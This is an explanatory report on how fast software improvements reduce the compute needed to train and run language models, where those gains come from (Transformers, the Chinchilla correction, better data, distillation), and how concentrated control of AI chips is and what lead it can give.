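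| Source | Data or method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, text prediction | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x, later 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scale, k from Llama models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Same study | Capability scale, ordinary least-squares regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Same study | Direct comparison of models at similar capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |
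| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3.6x | 2x to 37x |
| Scher for MIRI (2025) | Trend lines through 2023–2025 models | 16x (median) | 2x to 200x (80%, around his own guess of 20x) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement after reviewing the other estimates | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement may reflect a real change over time. The 2.7x figure covers 2012 to 2023, while Scher's models date from 2023 to 2025. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Ho and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because their test also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

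The rate of improvement can also fall as a field matures. Successive versions of one program for linear programming, a technique for finding the best use of limited resources, became over 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995. That is about 2.7x a year, the same as the 2024 estimate for language models. A later comparison, which Ho and colleagues also cite, found that better algorithms made such programs only 9 times as fast between about 2001 and 2020, or 1.1x a year. The most important advance in that later period was the ability to solve many problems that earlier programs could not, which measuring speed on old problems does not capture.

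The 2024 equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the equation will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute and understate software progress. If good methods instead let a laboratory use a smaller model, the equation will overstate software progress. Whitfill argued that the bias could go either way and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. The compute needed would then halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, a gain of only 1.1x a year. Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". It shows how wrong the estimate could be, but it isn't evidence that progress is that slow. Comparisons that don't use the equation, such as the one between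 GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, still suggest that the compute needed falls severalfold a year.

Tuning for benchmarks pushes the estimates up. Developers can train a model to do well on a popular test without improving it as much on other tasks. This makes newer models seem to have needed less compute for their capability than they did. Ho discounts the fast estimates only slightly for this, because models can apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

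Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning model, can make estimates of software progress too low or too high. The 2024 study leaves it out and so misses its gains. Later studies capture some of the gains, but companies publish so little about how much compute they use for post-training that researchers may leave out much of it, which would make models look more efficient than they are. The few estimates of post-training gains are crude. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year without explaining it, and Epoch AI researchers found that early reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks.

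People also disagree about what counts as software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4x a year, including better use of the hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by a self-described non-expert, argues that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of peak speed. The company buys more chips, the larger network slows them to 40 percent, and engineers get them back to 60. This last step makes training 1.5 times as fast, but an estimate of training compute based on the number of chips and 60 percent utilisation already includes that gain. Similarly, a new chip that handles shorter numbers needs new software to use them, and the saving can appear in both the hardware and software figures.

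### Catching up and moving the frontier

Most of these methods measure catch-up progress, since they start from a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better software rather than more compute.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed to match the stronger model. But it requires a stronger model to learn from, so by itself it does little for a company already in the lead. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 data because compute spent outside the final training run could distort the relationship between compute and capability.

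Even with distilled models excluded, the estimates differ between two groups of models. Software cut the compute requirement by 6x a year among the most capable models of their day, which are usually also very large. Among the models with the best software for their date, whatever their size, it cut the requirement by 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

By the same study's rough estimate, the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better software would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Software therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. This calculation assumes that software saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, which the team did not have enough data to check.

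Catch-up also seems to be fastest for new capabilities. In the seven years between AlexNet and the end of Hernandez and Brown's study, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 1.7x a year on average. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates, then software accounts for about 100, or 1.9x a year. By contrast, Scher's 16x comes from capabilities that were at most a few years old. The first model to reach a new level rarely uses compute efficiently, and other developers then train on its outputs.

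Software may reduce the computing power needed for a capability even faster before anyone has reached that capability. Hernandez and Brown warned that their 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image recognition for this reason. The methods of 2012 might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to match the best classifiers of 2019, if they could have matched them at all. Measurements that start from an existing capability leave out this part of the gain, and nobody has found a good way to quantify it.

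Forecasters need the frontier rate to estimate when a leading company could first build transformative AI, and the catch-up rate to estimate how long others would take to follow. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would match the leader's current model after about two years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, but after ten months if it fell by a factor of 16. Estimates of catch-up progress describe the best follower at each date, so other developers may take longer.

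### The cost of running a model

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can improve separately. For example, a company can spend more on training to produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Falling prices for AI services are therefore evidence about inference, and only indirectly about training.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models through a whole benchmark at different dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, and kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these, the price of a given score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7x a year on a mock mathematics competition. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, they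 had only 13 data points, and the interval of 0.7x to 32x includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

To separate software from other causes, the team looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many providers compete to offer them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. These prices fell 4.6x a year on the science questions and 4.7x in mathematics. Comparing these rates with those for all models suggests that shrinking profit margins had little effect on science prices but cut mathematics prices by a further 2.5x a year.

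The team then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left 3.2x a year for science and 3.3x for mathematics. The 90 percent intervals are about 1.5x to 7x for science and 1.4x to 8x for mathematics. The choice of hardware trend makes little difference. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that computing costs fall 30 percent a year. With Epoch AI's more recent figure of a 49 percent yearly rise in price-performance, the science estimate would be 3.1x.

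The choice of models matters much more. When every open-weight model is included, not just the best-value ones, the estimate drops to 1.9x a year for mathematics and 0.85x for science. Prices for the science questions still fell by 1.2x a year, but cheaper hardware alone should have cut them further. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many developers aim for something other than low cost on these tests, such as quick answers. The 3x figure describes the best-value models, and the average model has improved much less. Among all models, prices fell 31x a year for the highest band of science scores and only 1.7x for the lowest.

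*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the 3x yearly gain in inference efficiency is similar to the figure for training only by coincidence, because the inference gain comes mostly from distilling ever-better large models into small ones. If so, it doesn't support the training figure. Part of the inference gain also comes from using more compute in training. In earlier work that Tadepalli cites, cutting a model's inference compute tenfold took about 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

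Tadepalli most recently combined estimates of both kinds, giving half the weight to the 3.2x figure for inference. The other half is split equally among 2.7x for language-model training, 2.5x for image recognition, and a third figure of only 1.1x, which leaves out methods that save more in larger runs. The result is 2.5x a year, with a 95 percent range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Without the 1.1x figure, it would be about 2.9x. Tadepalli does not include the estimates of 6x to 20x from recent models, so the result is weak evidence against Ho's 10x.

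Customers pay for finished work, and its price does not always follow the price of a token. American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform (Fortune, 2026). Better software explains only part of this 41 percent fall, since businesses were also moving to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September.

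A low price per token saves less money when a model needs more tokens. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, reports the tokens and cost per task for a range of models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max works out at about $2 per million tokens, nine times the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 22 cents. But the DeepSeek model used five times as many tokens, so an attempt with Qwen cost only 1.8 times as much. Tasks that a model never solved accounted for between 83 and 99 percent of its total cost. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These figures do not adjust for the difficulty of the tasks each model solved.

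The top-scoring models have become more expensive to run, even as the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of that score rises tenfold. When they held running costs constant, the best-value models improved only about half as fast on the science questions and about 15 percent more slowly in mathematics. Estimates of training efficiency that rely on benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond probably include some of this effect, because a model that uses more compute to answer can reach a given score with less training compute.

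## Where do the software gains come from?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and differ in many details, but both are Transformers. If software improved 10x a year between them, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 are about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain such a gain.

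The software gains may come from many small inventions whose compute savings multiply, or from a few inventions that save more and more compute as training runs grow. Much of the gain may instead come from better training data.

### Testing small inventions

To find out how much compute an invention saves, researchers can run an ablation, in which they swap one component of a modern model for its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

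| Newer component | Older equivalent | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87x |
| AdamW, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05x |

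These savings do not multiply as earlier studies assumed. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted to their older forms. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trend lines gives 2.7 times.) They suggest that old components work better with one another than in a modern model.

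All the tested changes together, including the earlier switch to Transformers, gave a 7.9x gain at this small scale. Published estimates for three changes the team did not test are about 2x for one newer design, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all these gains gives about 76x. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the 2024 study by Ho's team implies a gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

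The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in 2024, also shows modest progress in small models. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The data stay the same, so any gain comes from better methods. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026, the FLOP required fell by about 1.6x a year, or roughly 30x in total. This reduction is larger than the gain measured in the ablations, but it includes inventions from after 2023 and tricks that contestants tuned to this task.

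In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view from reading the literature. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He also lists methods that make long inputs practical, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities such as handling images, which efficiency does not measure. Hardware tuning can save a lot at first, but its gains have a ceiling.

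Ablations can understate the value of inventions that make large runs possible. FlashAttention, for example, reduces the time and energy a Transformer needs without changing its FLOP count, and other methods mainly keep training stable. Without such methods, developers might not have been able to train their largest models. But these inventions cannot explain why the FLOP needed for a given loss fell by a factor of thousands.

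### LSTMs and Transformers

Before Transformers arrived in 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step, so information from the start of a long passage has to survive every later update. A Transformer uses attention, a mechanism that gives it direct access to any earlier token in its input. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits parallel chips, although comparing the two designs by FLOP doesn't capture that advantage.

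Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The revised 2026 version of their paper fits these scaling laws:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

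LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

L is again the loss and C the training compute, and the floor is 1.9. Ten times the compute cuts a Transformer's reducible error by 19 percent and an LSTM's by 14 percent, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Reaching a loss of 5.3 takes a Transformer about 10^15 FLOP and an LSTM 7.9 times as much. Reaching 4.4 takes a Transformer about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and an LSTM 29 times as much. In the original 2025 version, these two ratios were 6.3 and 26.

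Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some loss, and a new one needs C/f(C). The new method is a scale-dependent innovation if f(C) changes with C. A small test is enough to measure the saving if f(C) is the same at every scale, but it will understate the saving in a large run if f(C) rises with C.

Most inventions since 2017 did not noticeably change the slope. The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to almost two years of average progress, or about 7x at that study's rate. This is close to the gap at 10^15 FLOP, but far below what the fitted lines imply for large models.

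The LSTM results may understate how well LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse. They also found that removing dropout, a standard technique for preventing overfitting, improved the loss. But they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap with Transformers or change how it varies with scale.

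### The Chinchilla correction

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting earlier advice on how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size, so that ten times the compute would mean a model 5.4 times as large and a dataset only 1.9 times as large. In 2022, Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues use a version of the Hoffmann formula in which ten times the compute calls for a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much data.

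For a run of 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

The mistake wasted little compute in small runs. The paper's formulas imply that correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23, and would reduce it by a factor of more than 40 at 10^25. Byrnes thinks the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

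These savings are calculated, and the exact multipliers are doubtful because they depend on constants from the Chinchilla fit that Besiroglu's team could not reproduce.

### From small experiments to frontier models

The experiments were far below frontier scale. According to Epoch AI, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. Even the 26x gap depends on extrapolating the LSTM trend beyond those runs, because an LSTM would need almost 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10^16.

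The two gaps in the 2025 version are enough for a rough extrapolation. Between them, compute rises 30-fold and the Transformer's advantage rises 4.1-fold, so the advantage grows as about the 0.42 power of compute (ln 4.1 / ln 30). From 3 × 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP, compute rises another 3.3 million times. If the same power held all the way, the advantage would reach

26 × (3.3 × 10^6)^0.42 ≈ 14,000x

Ho reads a gain of over 20,000x from the paper's fitted line. The exponents in the 2026 revision give a slightly lower power (0.39) and a gain of about 8,000x at the same scale.

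The same pair of lines also gives different answers depending on which model is trained with 10^23 FLOP. If it is the Transformer, an LSTM would need about 8,000 times as much compute to match it. If it is the LSTM, it uses only about 650 times as much compute as a Transformer would need to match it, which is about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

To calculate their own total, Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute budget of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule contributes 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

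The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put this total at 6,930x, within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000x from earlier work. The revised total is lower than 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, even though the measured gaps between LSTMs and Transformers rose slightly. Making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger gives totals ranging from 485x to 35,860x, with the lines still matching the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. Rough agreement with 22,000x is therefore weak evidence that the total is right. The conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the total is more robust, because it held in all these tests.

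The 2.6x for everything else may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, save a constant 2x in compute. The research organisation Forethought disputes this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), citing one estimate of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20x at 10^20 FLOP, both of which rise with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary of its work, also objects that one of the comparisons behind the 2x did not train each design on the amount of data that suits it. A larger saving from mixture-of-experts models would bring the total closer to 22,000x and make even more of it scale-dependent.

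Software progress looks much slower when training compute is held constant. Using the study's 2025 figures, Forethought compares a total gain of 21,400x at the scale of frontier runs with 155x at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The compute requirement halves every 13 months at the constant scale, compared with every 7 months at the frontier.

### Measuring progress against an old baseline

Scale-dependent gains can make software appear to improve when nobody has improved it. In Byrnes's example, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. If Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, a study that uses LSTMs as its baseline would record a further tenfold gain over those seven years.

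Gundlach and colleagues calculate this effect for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over Transformers without the mixture-of-experts design stays at the 2x the team assumes. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with recent Transformers shows how much today's developers have gained from new methods. A forecaster who treated the 63 percent as a rate of future invention would be counting the benefit of larger training runs as software progress. Multiplying that rate by growth in training compute therefore assumes that compute keeps growing.

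### Better data

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers used the same dataset throughout, so they could not measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data account for a large share of the gains attributed to algorithms. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2, which has an almost identical design and training set-up but performs far worse. He attributes most of the difference to the data. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions written by AI systems.

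AI companies also pay heavily for data. Millidge estimates that two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have around $1 billion in yearly revenue, and believes most of it comes from large AI laboratories. This money pays for experts to write questions and worked answers. Companies also commission practice environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), such as detailed copies of commercial websites.

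Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, later ran a small experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe for building a model. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses much more sophisticated filtering. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

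Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. Multiplying them gives 44x, but switching from the 2019 data and recipes to those of 2025 improved efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Patel and Han conclude that the gains are mostly independent, because adding the separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that are independent on benchmark scores need not multiply when converted into compute savings.

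Which data is better depends on the test. The Pile, a later dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText in this experiment. Patel and Han think that much of this specialised material was of little use on tests that were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

Byrnes also gives data the largest role when he breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. He tentatively splits the roughly 100-fold gain from software into 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from better use of the hardware. Karpathy trained nanochat on a carefully selected set of educational pages, and the test probably favoured this training because it measured reasoning and knowledge.

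The largest compute savings may come from distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT that kept 97 percent of the original's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A developer that trained both would have used about 3 percent more compute than for BERT alone. Estimates for models trained on a larger model's synthetic data have the same problem, because they usually count only the smaller model's training.

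Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress. Ho considers better data important but is not convinced that it is enough to explain the progress.

### Why filtering helps less in large runs

Filtering the training data helps small runs most. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal et al., 2024), a study of models that link images with text, found that short training runs did best when they kept only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples. In runs 20 times as long, the ranking reversed, and the loosest filter tested, which kept 40 percent, did best. A strict filter leaves less data, so a long run has to repeat the same examples many times, and each repetition teaches the model less.

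Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large language models can perform best when trained on unfiltered text. They sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared the sample with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2 percent of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, at every length of training they tried. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions if they were trained for long enough. Some of the larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

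Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full pool of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and would take almost five years to reach if training compute grew 5x a year. The estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. If it is right, filtering still helps today's frontier runs, but its benefit will shrink as they grow. Patel and Han likewise warn that better data may matter less in models larger than theirs.

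### Loss and performance on tasks

The evidence for data and the evidence for scale-dependent innovations mostly come from different measures. The 22,000x figure is based on text prediction. Training on more mathematics exercises could greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics benchmark but would probably do little to improve its predictions of ordinary text. In the discussion under Millidge's post, a co-author of the LSTM study says that researchers do not understand well how loss relates to performance on tasks, and that the team never claimed that better data would fill the gap in its total.

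Scale-dependent innovations can therefore explain much of the 2024 estimate, which measures loss, but not the higher estimates from recent benchmarks. Data could explain more of the benchmark gains. But Patel and Han also measured benchmarks, and they found a gain of only 1.57x a year from data and model recipes combined. They note that their runs were too small to capture many scale-dependent gains, and that they did not test synthetic data or writing by paid experts.

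### Recent gains with little growth in compute

According to Ho's review, AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The two large scale-dependent changes cannot easily explain this, because developers had known about both since 2022 and the advantage of either one grows only when training runs get larger. They also do little to explain Scher's estimate that compute requirements fell 16x a year among models from 2023 to 2025. Ho thinks better data explains the recent gains more easily, although the benefits of better data could also depend on scale.

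Reinforcement learning is hard to assign to any one explanation. Forethought thinks its use in training reasoning models is probably the greatest single advance of the last few years. It is a new method, but it also needs new data, namely problems with answers that a computer can check. It may also depend on scale, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Nobody has measured how its savings change with compute, and neither Gundlach's team nor Patel and Han included it in their experiments.

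Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which methods to pursue. The largest runs by Patel and Han used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4, and the LSTM study used even less. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some methods may hurt small models but help large ones, in which case a laboratory that tested them only in small runs would discard them.

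## Who controls AI chips, and how large a lead does control give?

Several kinds of company share control over the chips that large training runs need, and a company can dominate one stage of the supply chain but have little power over the next. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Fabrication plants use these machines to make processors that Nvidia, Google and others design. Memory makers supply the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and packaging plants join the two. Cloud companies buy most of the finished chips, and AI developers rent many of them.

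### How concentrated each layer is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one firm's market share as a fraction. A market split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three firms scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

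Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this index to the AI supply chain, using figures as of July 2026.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 |
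| Cloud services | Top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | Largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu gives only the leading share for two more layers. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors, and one company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators (chips built for AI work). That 86 percent share alone would put the index at about 7,400.

Advanced lithography is therefore a monopoly, and packaging is close to one, because TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has only small competitors there. Cloud services and AI models are not monopolies.

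The two lowest scores are based on imperfect proxies. The cloud score covers all cloud services, not just AI chips. The score for model use is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most Claude users probably don't go through it. The real market for AI models could be much more concentrated than the score of 1,150 indicates.

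Individual countries control some of the narrowest points in the supply chain. China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so Akimitsu argues that a higher price would hardly matter, but a complete cutoff could halt production. No country controls the whole chain, and several could seriously damage the others.

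### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. It estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, less than any of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

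Five companies from one country own most AI chips, but they compete with one another. Google, the largest owner, has only 25 percent, and Meta has about 10. If many small owners hold the chips outside these five companies, ownership would score between 1,150 and 1,500 on the concentration index, which is below the American threshold.

The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column assumes a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

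| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

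The world total is uncertain. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation. The five developers' combined 6.1 million would be 38 to 51 percent of that total. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems for social media and advertising, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

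OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. DeepMind probably uses less than half of Google's chips, since Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business. A company can also have more chips than it wants to use. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

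Use of AI chips may become more concentrated than ownership. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. Continuing at 4x a year would require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

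### How control of chips becomes capability

The simplest use for extra chips is a larger training run. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, ten times the training compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold advantage in compute equals about eight months of progress. Their lowest and highest estimates of this effect give six and ten months.

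By the same rough arithmetic, a developer that goes from a tenth of the world's chips to four tenths gains a lead of about five months. This is less than the ten months that training compute takes to grow fourfold, because better software also advances the frontier in that time. If OpenAI had used every AI chip in operation at the end of 2025, it would have had about nine times its actual compute, giving it an eight-month lead.

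Taking over the world's chips would give a lead of only eight months, but that calculation assumes the owner just trains a bigger model. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, not final training runs. A million H100-equivalents can handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas, closer to full scale. If that speeds up software progress, the lead keeps growing after the one-time gain from a larger training run.

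The chips that trained a model can later run copies of it as workers. With ten times the chips, a company can run ten times as many copies of the same model and assign them to its own research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the resulting speed-up was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Owning chips also lowers costs, because the owner does not pay a cloud company's margin. Google also avoids Nvidia's margin by using its own TPUs. Lower costs let a company offer the same service at a lower price or run a model for longer on each problem.

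An owner can also refuse to sell or rent chips to rivals. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its control of a bottleneck to keep rivals out of a market that depends on it. This is the only use of chip control that holds others back directly, and it can extend a lead well beyond eight months if rivals cannot find chips elsewhere. So far, the large American owners have mostly chosen to rent out their chips. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic although both develop models that compete with Claude, and xAI did the same with Colossus.

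### Could chip makers keep the gains for themselves?

Nvidia already captures a large part of AI spending. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, it earned a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its fiscal third quarter of 2026, or 56 cents on every dollar.

A chip maker might go further and run the AI systems itself. If the best methods became public and AI labour became extremely valuable, chips would be the scarce input. A company that made them could keep them, run models at manufacturing cost and rent out its spare capacity. It would not have to train a model, because open-weight models are only months behind the best. A fab such as TSMC would be in a stronger position than a designer such as Nvidia, because it has its customers' designs and they have no factories.

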